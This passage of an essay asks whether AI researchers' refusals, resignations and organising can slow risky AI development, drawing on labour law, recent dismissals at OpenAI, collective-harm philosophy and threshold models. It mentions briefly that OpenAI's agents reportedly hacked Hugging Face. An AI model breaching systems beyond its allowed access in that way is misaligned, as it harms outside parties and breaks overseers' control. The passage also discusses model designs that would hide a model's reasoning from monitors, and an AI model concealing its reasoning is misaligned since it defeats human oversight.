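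Even a protected strike is risky, because the company may hire replacements and keep them afterwards. The Act also excludes supervisors, which could leave out a senior researcher who manages a team and has the most power. And the law is moving in employers' favour. In September 2026 the National Labor Relations Board returned to an older test for employees who misbehave during protected activity, according to The National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026). Under that test, an employer may discipline them if it can show that it would have done the same without the protected activity. The Board's general counsel also plans to challenge precedents on concerted activity, according to The National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for August 2026* (2026).

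Alexander thinks bargaining power matters more than any of this. OpenAI's employees showed theirs in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. He was back within days. Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, so signing was fairly safe, but several employees known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed. The revolt also brought down a board whose job was to restrain the company. Employees can force a company to change course, but they will use that power for whatever most of them want.

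### Agreements between staff of rival companies

Organised employees might also be able to coordinate a slowdown across companies, which their bosses can't easily do. Two competing companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, whereas agreements between unions attract less scrutiny. Alexander imagines OpenAI's leaders ordering researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. The researchers object, and Altman says that Anthropic will build it if they don't. The researchers then ask the organised staff at Anthropic whether they would strike if their company tried to build it. If they would, neither company needs to fear that the other will build it.

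He admits that this example may be borderline legal, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design. He hopes the rest of the industry, or a government, will adopt the agreement as a standard. He also says that court cases might not finish before AGI arrives, and that the publicity would be good anyway. The publicity may help the movement, but employees would still have to pay their lawyers.

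Cooperation of this kind has begun on a small scale. In February 2026, groups representing workers at several large technology companies jointly opposed Pentagon demands to drop safeguards on the use of AI (Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, 2026). In July, staff from rival AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter (reported by Fortune). Neither group promised to stop working if its demands were not met.

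Alexander also thinks organised staff can be useful at a company they already trust. Executives find it hard to make believable promises, because nobody inside can enforce them. If a company has promised to bring in independent evaluators, its employees can ask for a date and complain publicly if the company misses it.

He thinks the researchers have little time, because AI systems that do AI research could start to make them obsolete as soon as 2027, and they would lose their bargaining power along with their jobs. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that AI has already eroded the bargaining power of tech workers in general. In an interview with Smith, in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, the organiser JS Tan also says that companies used to give way to open letters, as Google did over its military contract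 Project Maven, but later began to retaliate against people who wrote them.

If the deadline is real, employees would do better to demand things that will last, such as outside inspectors with a contract or the company's public support for a law. A promise that depends on the threat of a strike will be worth little once the company can do without the strikers.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

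Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon published his resignation from Anthropic. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, the Coalition started informally, with the aim of strengthening safeguards and helping employees act together to hold their companies to their safety promises. Mishkin addressed people who were considering leaving, and urged those who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage. Alexander says the Coalition supports employees who want to organise and is exploring different ways of doing so.

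After Coxon's post, workers urged executives at their companies to pause development, and they discussed what to do in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, which suggests that plenty of people were willing to sign letters, but not that they would strike. Anthropic and OpenAI were also planning to go public within a year, which gave many of their employees a financial reason to avoid trouble.

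### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had been working on the kind of agreement Alexander describes. By August he and others had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's written reasoning. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

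In September The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, and the company began looking for a leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's account, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company called them to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

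OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. They said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it agreed with the three about keeping models' reasoning visible. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

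All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he says OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked almost a year earlier for her access to be removed, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't a problem.

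Wiblin found the stated reasons weak and thought they were probably a pretext, because they differed from person to person even though the dismissals were simultaneous. Alexander thinks the accusations now look false and that OpenAI most likely fired people close to the leak to make a point. But OpenAI has said it is withholding some of its reasons, so outsiders can't rule out a serious breach. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company had earlier dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024, over an alleged leak, an accusation he also disputed.

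The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. People who might have drafted the next agreement between companies may be less willing to do so after seeing what happened to those who drafted this one.

### What the law protects

In 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn". Their demands included an anonymous way to report dangers and an end to retaliation (VentureBeat). The employees argued that whistleblower laws are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many AI risks involve nothing illegal (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*).

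California has since filled part of that gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the Act covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

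That list doesn't include journalists or outside safety groups, so the Act might protect Korbak's complaints to his managers but doesn't cover his conversations with METR as such. Other employees in California have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

Federal law protects people who report securities fraud, which would matter if a company misled investors about its safety. It also lets an employee reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would cover AI workers nationwide. The European Union's general whistleblower directive extends to breaches of the AI Act, and in limited circumstances it protects people who go public.

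Protection under state law may not last. Wiblin says the federal bill Anthropic circulated would have cancelled most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York, though the company has promised to rewrite that part.

A legal right also does little to protect employees whose employer can disguise its reasons for acting against them. Alexander recommends that employees speak to Psst, a non-profit that gives legal advice to worried tech workers, before they do anything. He says some companies check how often each person opened a document that later leaked, because they expect someone agonising over it to read it repeatedly. People also give themselves away by complaining internally before taking the same complaint outside the company.

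### Who organises the organisers?

The main objection to this view comes from Mancur Olson. The benefits of organising are themselves shared, so employees can free-ride on the colleagues who risk their jobs to organise. Telling people to organise therefore seems to replace one collective action problem with another.

A conditional commitment is a partial answer. Suppose a company employs 2,000 researchers and will drop a dangerous project if at least 500 of them refuse to work on it. If fewer than 500 refuse, each of them loses her job, which costs her the equivalent of 30 months' pay. If 500 or more refuse, the company can't fire them all, and each loses only one month's pay. A researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that enough colleagues will join her. If she refuses unconditionally, her expected cost is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 30, or 18.4 months' pay.

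Now suppose she signs a pledge to refuse, which takes effect only once 500 colleagues have signed. If too few sign, she keeps working and loses nothing. If the chance that enough will sign is still 40%, her expected cost falls to 0.4 months' pay. That chance should also rise, since the condition makes it safer for everyone else to join.

Olson's reply to such pledges is still a serious objection. Suppose the researcher values the end of the project at ten months' pay. If 500 others sign anyway, she saves a month's pay by not signing. Signing gains her nine months' pay, but only if exactly 499 others sign. If there is a 40% chance that 500 or more others will sign, a purely selfish researcher should sign only if the chance of exactly 499 is above about 4.4%. When she is guessing how many of 2,000 colleagues will sign, that chance will usually be much smaller.

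So the pledge removes the fear of acting alone, but not the temptation to free-ride. Still, it greatly reduces the pay an employee risks by acting on conscience. A company may have very few employees who would risk 18 months' pay on principle, but several hundred who would risk less than one month's. Organisers could also offer a selective incentive, such as a legal defence fund that covers only people who signed.

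The pledge can also fail if some people sign and then back out, or if outsiders add false names. If one signatory in ten doesn't act, 500 names produce only 450 refusals, and those 450 people lose the protection they were counting on. The organisers would need about 556 signatures to expect 500 refusals, and more for a safe margin. A lawyer could check each signatory's identity and keep the names secret until the pledge takes effect.

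The company may also find the organisers before the pledge reaches 500 names, and until then the pledge protects no one. Somebody has to write it, pay the lawyer and persuade colleagues. Employees can free-ride on this work too, but the problem is smaller, because ten committed people might be enough and in a group of ten everyone notices who isn't helping. Some of the ten can be people the company has no power to dismiss. Mishkin, for instance, had already left OpenAI when she announced the Coalition.

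Rivals outside the pledge are harder to deal with. If OpenAI's researchers refuse and Meta's don't, the project may move to Meta. The pledge could require 500 signatures at each of three companies before it binds anybody. But if each company independently has a 60% chance of reaching that number, the chance that all three will is only about 22%. Adding companies makes the agreement more useful but less likely to take effect, and a company whose staff never sign can still ignore it.

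### A licence to build AI

Inga Strümke, Marija Slavkovik and Vince Madai want AI developers to be bound by a shared professional code, as doctors are. Doctors can refuse unethical instructions more easily because a hospital manager knows that any replacement would be bound by the same code. As Kaushik (2022) summarises their argument in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, a developer who objects to her company's product has to choose between doing the right thing and keeping her job. The three think that legislation alone is too slow to help her, and that banning everything potentially unethical would hold back useful work.

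They propose a compulsory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems. National organisations would keep registers of developers, and developers who broke the profession's code could lose their licences, even if their employers had ordered them to break it. They want to remove the excuse that someone else would do the work. In the earlier example, a project had 200 posts and 1,000 people were qualified to fill them, 150 of whom had no objection to the project. If the code forbade it, those 150 would also have to refuse.

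The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because doctors broadly agree about what harms a patient, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether building more powerful models is reckless or urgently necessary. A code that most of them would accept might cover biased hiring software but not the race between frontier companies. Strümke and her colleagues concede that codes may work less well than they hope.

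Medical codes are also enforceable because the law forbids people to practise without a licence. An AI licence would need the same backing from a legislature, so even if the profession wrote the rules, they would bind all developers, though only in countries that required the licence. Developers would still have to organise to get the law passed.

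## Does one person's contribution make a difference?

The four views differ partly because they rest on different factual assumptions about how much changes when one person adds or withdraws her work. A researcher who resigns may inspire colleagues to follow her, but her departure also has a direct effect, which would be the same if nobody learned why she left. Many people in large organisations think they have no direct effect. Some say their share is too small to matter, and others say somebody else would take their place.

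### Bandits and torturers

Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells Jonathan Glover's story of a hundred bandits who descend on a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit eats one villager's meal. The next week the bandits are hungry again but have qualms. They notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans, and that a single bean gives too little pleasure for anyone to notice. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as they did the week before, but each bandit can excuse himself by saying that he did nobody any noticeable harm.

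Each bandit has still eaten 100 beans, which is one villager's lunch. Glover concluded that a person's share of such a harm is a fraction of the whole, not zero. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics class, also describes an error that Glover called a size illusion. Someone sees that her donation won't end a famine and concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone, though it might save a life. A researcher makes the same mistake if she reasons that the AI race will go on without her, so leaving changes nothing.

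A student in the class objected that a fair share of a harm can still be tiny. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog, but nobody adds much, so it isn't clear that any one driver is doing wrong. The objection is fair, because Glover's principle rules out counting a share as zero but doesn't determine how big it is.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers, each with his own victim. At first, each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

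If effects too small to notice can't make an act wrong, none of the torturers acts wrongly any more, even though their victims suffer as much as before. Parfit rejects this because he thinks pain can get worse by an amount nobody notices. Otherwise, no single turn would make the pain worse, and after a thousand turns the victim would be no worse off than at the start, which is absurd. On Parfit's view, each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, and these amounts add up to as much pain as he used to inflict on one person.

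For people who can't believe in pain that nobody notices, Parfit offers another explanation, that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why someone whose act makes no difference should count as part of the group that does the harm. Christopher Kutz answers that the person intends to play a part in it. Nefsky replies that this may make the person accountable without showing that he should have acted differently. In one of Kutz's examples, a man fetches the drinks while his friend spreads their picnic blanket over a flower bed. The man may owe the gardener an apology even though he did nothing wrong.

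Nefsky argues that appeals to participation or fairness give a person a reason to act only if the act could play a significant part in bringing about the outcome. If she is right, people who refuse to work on AI can't set aside the question of their own effect as easily as Kutz's theory suggests.

### One chicken in twenty-five

Many harms increase in jumps rather than with each contribution. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25. It makes no difference to his orders whether he has sold 7 chickens or 23, but when he has sold 25, he orders another crate, and a farm raises and kills 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many he has sold has a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing and a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 birds to suffer. Since 1/25 × 25 = 1, her purchase adds one bird on average. The size of the crate doesn't change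 this average. With crates of 100, she would be a quarter as likely to trigger an order, but the order would be four times as big.

Kagan then corrects this account by noting that a customer's purchase affects the butcher's order only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, whatever her place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher would still order two crates if any one of them had stayed at home, because there would still have been a 50th customer. If exactly 50 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying at home. For a customer who knows nothing about the total, the chance that it is a multiple of 25 is still 1 in 25.

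The same reasoning applies to deadlines. Suppose an AI company releases models only on the first of the month, and one researcher's absence sets a project back an hour. Usually the model comes out on the same day. But a month has about 730 hours, so there is roughly a 1 in 730 chance that the lost hour makes the project miss its date and wait another month. On average, her absence delays the release by an hour.

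Kagan allows one exception. If a customer somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, she would know that her own purchase changed nothing. Kagan accepts that its consequences would then give her no reason not to buy one, but he thinks shoppers almost never know exactly how many others will buy.

### Slack

Shoppers can know that they are nowhere near a trigger without knowing the exact total. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) gives the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that a buyer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 extra shirts, or one extra shirt on average. But she triggers them only if exactly 18,000 other people buy shirts that month, which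 is far less likely. If Richard's sales follow a bell curve around 15,000, with about 95% of months inside his usual range, the chance is roughly one in 80 billion, and her purchase adds about 0.00000006 of a shirt on average.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have slack like Richard's, though less of it. Supermarkets sell expired meat to dog food plants. Ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly based on their land, finances and feed costs, so a tiny change in the price of beef hardly affects their decision. The slack doesn't have to be large as long as it is reliable. Similarly, one vote is very unlikely to decide an election when everyone knows one candidate has a comfortable lead.

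AI companies have slack too. A project that always finishes two weeks before its release date can lose an hour without delaying the release. Having more qualified applicants than posts is another kind of slack. In the earlier example of a project with 200 posts and 1,000 qualified people, one person's refusal leaves an extra post empty only if at least 800 of the others also refuse. A candidate who knows that hardly anyone is refusing can tell that her own refusal wouldn't leave an extra post empty.

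Alastair Norcross, who had made much the same argument as Kagan about giving up meat, answered that such objections don't undermine their calculations. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, gives a different reply, which depends on how many people would have to change their behaviour to affect the outcome. If that is more than the number willing to change, their efforts are futile as a group as well as individually. The advice to each of them is then the same as the advice to all of them, so there is no paradox. This reply is logically neat but won't comfort anyone who hopes to stop a project, since in the example of the 200 posts, 700 people could refuse together and still leave no post empty.

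The harder cases are those where the group could succeed. Budolfson quotes an older argument by Allan Gibbard about people who cheat during a gas shortage. The total harm is the sum of what each cheat adds in turn, so if the total is a calamity, some of the cheats must have added to it. Similarly, if progress would slow by 700 hours a year when 1,000 researchers left, each departure would slow it by 0.7 hours on average, and if some departures had no effect, others would have to slow it by more. A researcher who has no idea where she comes in the sequence should count her own departure as 0.7 hours.

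But she usually does have some idea. If she leaves today, with almost everyone else still at work, she is among the first, and the company's reserves may absorb the early departures. So it matters what kind of job she has. Budolfson's objection is strong if she holds a junior post with a thousand good applicants, because the company can easily replace her. It is weak if the company can't fill the posts it already has, because some task will be left undone whenever one more person goes.

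### Harms without a trigger

The harmless torturers are a problem for Kagan's view because no single switch seems to make the pain suddenly worse. He therefore argues that Parfit's case is impossible. Suppose a victim is attached to a machine with a thousand switches and is asked after each one whether he is in pain. With no switches on, he says no. If no switch ever feels different from the last, he must give the same answer after every switch, including the thousandth. But by then he is in agony, so at least one switch must have felt different from the one before. As in the chicken case, each torturer therefore has some chance of having flipped a switch that mattered.

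Nefsky thinks some harms have no such trigger. In her version of another of Parfit's cases, ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand men lie in the desert, terribly thirsty. The water goes into a cart, and the men share it equally. One more pint gives each man one more drop, too little to change how he feels. As Venkatesh (2023) summarises her view in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, any threshold (a number of contributions at which the outcome changes) is so vague that a single pint could never take the total across it.

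Kagan's argument has the same form as an ancient puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a grain to something that isn't a heap never seems to turn it into one, yet a million grains are a heap. Most people don't conclude that there is an exact number at which a heap begins. Nefsky says this is a paradox for philosophers to confront, and that Kagan can't simply use it as a proof.

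Philosophy, et cetera (2013) answered that such cases are always misdescribed, because either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and the expected effect is much the same. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) says that Nefsky has found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but hasn't shown that his conclusion is false, which seems reasonable. Gibbard's sum also counts against her view, since the men's relief has to come from the individual contributions, but she could reply that vague harms don't have exact sizes to add up.

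The dispute matters less in AI development than it might seem to. There may be no exact day on which a model becomes dangerous, just as there may be no exact drop of water that relieves a man's thirst. But an hour's delay is still a real difference, and people can decide what it is worth without settling the dispute.

### When someone else takes the job

None of this deals with replacement. In Glover's example, no one replaces a bandit who stays at home, so the villagers keep 100 beans. But if another bandit is waiting outside the village to take his place, the villagers keep none, and his absence makes no difference even though his share was large.

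Venkatesh argues that Kagan's reply doesn't work for Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist offered a job at a weapons laboratory. George's taking the job may matter enormously in one sense, because the work goes ahead only if somebody takes it. But if another chemist will certainly take the job if George declines, and will do equivalent research, George's expected effect is zero, because his choice doesn't have even a small chance of a large effect.

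However, replacement is usually only partial. Venkatesh points out that a person who emits a tonne less carbon may free up a permit that lets a company emit more, so total emissions probably fall by less than a tonne. Similarly, when a worker leaves, employers have to pay slightly more to attract others, which draws in some people who wouldn't otherwise have joined but also makes employers hire slightly fewer people.

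Economists measure these reactions with elasticities. Let s be the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay rises by 1%, and let d be the percentage by which the number that employers want falls. If one person withdraws from a field of N workers and pay rises by a fraction g, the change in employment must be the same whether one counts workers or filled posts:

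sNg − 1 = −dNg, so Ng = 1/(s + d).

Employment therefore falls by dNg = d/(s + d).

With s = 1 and d = 0.5, employment falls by a third of a worker, because the slightly higher pay attracts the equivalent of two-thirds of a worker as a replacement.

Now suppose the field has 5,000 researchers, and that its speed is proportional to their number raised to the power 0.4. The power is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share computers, so doubling their number raises the speed by only about 32%. Losing a third of a worker reduces the number of researchers by one part in 15,000, and the speed by about 0.4 times that. Over a year, this delays progress by about 14 minutes.

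All these numbers are invented, and the table shows how the delay changes if the elasticities are different.

| Situation | s | d | Fall in employment | Delay per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 of a worker | 14 minutes |
| Newcomers can easily learn the work | 4 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 5 minutes |
| Employers insist on full teams | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 4 minutes |
| Hardly anyone else can do the work | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 35 minutes |

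If nobody replaced her, the delay would be 42 minutes. The formula assumes that replacements are as good as she is and that she leaves the field. If she moves to a rival AI company, the field hasn't lost anyone.

The same reasoning applies to joining a field. With the same elasticities, a researcher who joins a field of safety research adds only a third of a worker to it, because her arrival leaves fewer openings or lower pay for others. She adds more if her employer has money and unfilled posts, as Yoshua Bengio says LawZero does.

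Dismissing a fourteen-minute delay as negligible may be another case of Glover's size illusion. If a year's delay would lower the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one percentage point, a fourteen-minute delay would save about 2,100 lives on average. If AI is instead harmless and would save a million lives a year through better medicine, the same delay would lead to about 27 deaths. These figures are also invented, and they depend far more on how dangerous AI is than on how easily a company can replace one person.

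### Rare specialists and their pay

A rare specialist could have a much larger effect. For example, there might be only 50 people who know how to keep a very large training run from failing, and newcomers might need years to learn. If s is 0.1 and d is 0.5, employment among these specialists falls by 0.83 of a worker, or 1.7%, when one leaves. If the field's speed is proportional to their number raised to the power 0.2, her departure delays it by about 29 hours a year. That is 125 times the delay in the first example, mostly because she is one of 50 people instead of one of 5,000.

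The effect of one person leaving should shrink as others learn the work. A specialist who leaves in the middle of a training run may be impossible to replace that month, but if high pay attracts students to the subject, others will make up more of the lost work over five years than over five weeks.

Scott Alexander claims in Astral Codex Ten that good AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable, which suggests that some of them are in this position, but he offers no data. If he is right, the fact that very high pay hasn't produced enough researchers would suggest that supply responds slowly to pay.

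Very high pay doesn't show that the work would stop without a particular person, because even small differences between people are worth a lot of money to companies. Suppose a model will earn its company $5 billion, and the best candidate for a job would make it 1% more valuable than the second-best candidate would. The company can sensibly pay the best candidate up to $50 million more, even though the second-best would do the job 99% as well.

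A company that loses a researcher can hire an equally skilled one from a competitor. The field still has one fewer researcher, but the company left short is the one least willing to pay for a replacement. A researcher who leaves the field to slow the leading company may therefore slow a weaker rival instead.

Alexander's own argument is mostly about groups of researchers, who he says are "hard to replace en masse". This is more plausible than the claim that each one is irreplaceable. A company that loses one specialist can share her work among her colleagues for a while, but not if they have left too. Scarcity doesn't protect every researcher from dismissal, either. OpenAI presumably thought it could manage without the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

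### When AI systems do the research

A company may not need to hire a replacement for a researcher if an AI system can do her work. Alexander forecasts that this might begin in 2027. He suggests that organised employees should demand the information needed to measure how fast AI is speeding up its own development. For now, outsiders have to rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

Automation also changes the meaning of d/(s + d) for research, because the formula measures lost workers, not lost output. Suppose cheap AI labour makes employers much readier to do without a person when pay rises, so that d goes from 0.5 to 4 while s stays at 1. When a researcher leaves, human employment now falls by 0.8 of a worker instead of a third. But if AI systems do 95% of the work she leaves undone, the field loses only 4% of a researcher's output, and the delay drops from 14 minutes a year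 to less than two. She is then easier to replace, although the employment figure alone suggests the opposite.

If AI systems write code and run experiments but people still choose which experiments to run, a company will depend more on the few who choose well. Their departures could matter more for a time, but hardly at all once AI can make those choices too.

### Why the weakest link is the hardest case

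In the cases so far, the researcher adds to a total or subtracts from it. Even a short delay is useful, and so is a safety test that finds one fault but misses others. Preventing a technology altogether is different if any capable company could build it. Prevention is then a weakest-link good, so her contribution helps only if everyone else does their part.

Suppose six companies could each build a system that would certainly kill everyone, and one employee's refusal to work on it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping her company's project. If each of the other five companies is 95% likely to refrain, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is about 77%, and her refusal has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of preventing the system from being built. If each is only 20% likely to refrain, the chance that all five do is about 1 in 3,100, and her refusal has about a 1 in 3 million chance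 of preventing it.

With eight billion lives at stake, even a 1 in 3 million chance of making the difference is worth about 2,600 lives on average, so Kagan could say that she has a strong reason to refuse. But if the other companies are each 2% likely to refrain instead of 20%, the expected number of lives saved falls by a factor of 100,000, to about a fortieth of one life. Nobody can estimate those chances well enough to say which figure is closer to the truth. If several rivals are openly racing, she is much like a shopper who knows that the day's sales are nowhere near a multiple of 25.

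Parfit's principle about groups doesn't help the researcher either. Under this principle, each person with a pint of water should pour it into the cart if she believes enough others will do the same. A researcher who expects her company's rivals to carry on doesn't believe enough others will refuse, so the principle gives her no reason to refuse unless she first finds grounds to expect otherwise.

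## Does one person's act change what others do?

If a researcher's refusal matters only when enough others refuse too, its effect depends largely on whether she can give them a reason to. Withdrawing her own work might delay AI by a few minutes a year. But if her resignation leads ten colleagues to leave, or persuades a chief executive to slow down, it has a much larger effect than the loss of her work. However, two people can do the same thing, for the same reasons and with the same personal sacrifice, and only one of them may be noticed and start a movement.

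### Granovetter's two crowds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before he will. Cautious people have high thresholds because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter when there are many. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, the two of them are enough to bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

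If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter observed that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The instigator's act therefore brings in 99 people in the first crowd and nobody in the second. If the person with threshold 50 had stayed home, the first riot would have stopped at 50 people. Suppose each rioter counts himself and everyone who wouldn't have rioted without him. The instigator counts 100, the next person 99, and the last person 1. Each count is correct, but because they overlap, they add up to 5,050 rioters in a crowd of 100. Similarly, a movement's founder and dozens of its early joiners may each be right that it would have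 failed without them.

Granovetter also gave a general rule. If r is the share of a crowd already acting, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r, then F(r) will be acting at the next step. The process stops when F(r) = r. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve centered on 25. If about two-thirds of them lie between 13 and 37, the process stops at about four people. If the curve is slightly wider, with two-thirds between 12 and 38, everyone joins. The average person is equally cautious in both crowds, so a survey of average opinion would not show which crowd was about to act.

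An instigator can't see other people's thresholds, but she can guess how reliably each person will follow. If each person in the line joins with probability 0.9 once everyone ahead of her has joined, the instigator in a crowd of 100 can expect about nine followers. If the probability is 0.5, she can expect one, and if it is 0.99, about 62. Her expected influence is very sensitive to a number she is unlikely to estimate well.

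The model also bears on the dispute about leaving or staying. Suppose the 100 people are researchers deciding whether to strike, and the one with threshold 1 quietly resigned a month earlier. When the instigator walks out, nobody follows, because the person who would have been second no longer works there. A public resignation might have made up for this if the others had counted it as a first step towards a strike. People with high thresholds aren't necessarily less worried. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, and an engineer whose visa depends on her job is in a similar position.

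Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated crowds whose members sometimes act a little before their threshold or fail to act after it. Under one version of its formula, someone who needs 2% of the crowd to act and sees only 1% acting still has about a 45% chance of joining at that step. With this small amount of randomness, one missing person no longer reliably stops the process, and most of the unpredictability disappears. A crowd without an instigator can also start acting by accident.

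If people are this random, a single act rarely decides the outcome, since someone else will probably do something similar before long. The instigator mainly gets the others to act sooner. The person who speaks first would then be replaceable in the same way as the person who writes the code. But Macy and Evtushenko's results come from simulations, which don't show how random real people are.

### Would people cooperate if others did?

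Threshold models assume that people respond to what others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested this with 44 students at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics. Each student in a group of four received 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A student therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one she contributed, whatever the others did, but if all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

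Each student filled in a table stating how much she would contribute if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. She also made one ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do. The researchers then chose one student in each group at random and applied her table to the other three's ordinary contributions, so every entry might affect real money. The students played only once, so they couldn't hope to earn a reputation for generosity or persuade the others to be generous later.

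Of the 44 students, 22 generally gave more when the others gave more, and 13 gave nothing whatever the others did. Six raised their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens, then gave less. The remaining three followed other patterns. Many people therefore cooperate if others do, so leading by example may encourage them to contribute.

Most conditional cooperators gave slightly less than the others did, and only four matched them exactly. Fischbacher and colleagues thought this might explain why contributions usually fall when people play such games repeatedly. If everyone in a large group starts by giving 10 tokens and then gives 90% of the previous round's average, the average falls to about 6 after five more rounds. If half of them instead give nothing after the first round and the rest still give 90% of the average, it falls below 0.2. A large minority of free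 riders can ruin cooperation even when most people are willing to do nearly their share.

Group size also matters. In a group of four, a student who gives six more tokens raises the average that each of the others sees by two tokens. In a company with 2,000 researchers, the same increase would raise it by 0.003. In a large group, one person's example can have much effect only if people notice her in particular. The students also risked only a few francs, whereas someone who resigns risks a career, so the experiment is better evidence that people respond to each other than that they would resign because a colleague did.

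### The minority that changed a name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked at how many people it takes to change what a group already does. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it without consulting each other. The researchers paid them if the names matched and penalised them if they didn't. Although nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, every group soon settled on a single name.

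The researchers then brought in confederates who insisted on a different name. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and they failed in all five. By the last round, an average of 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and they won over most of the ordinary members every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success, much as one person did in Granovetter's square.

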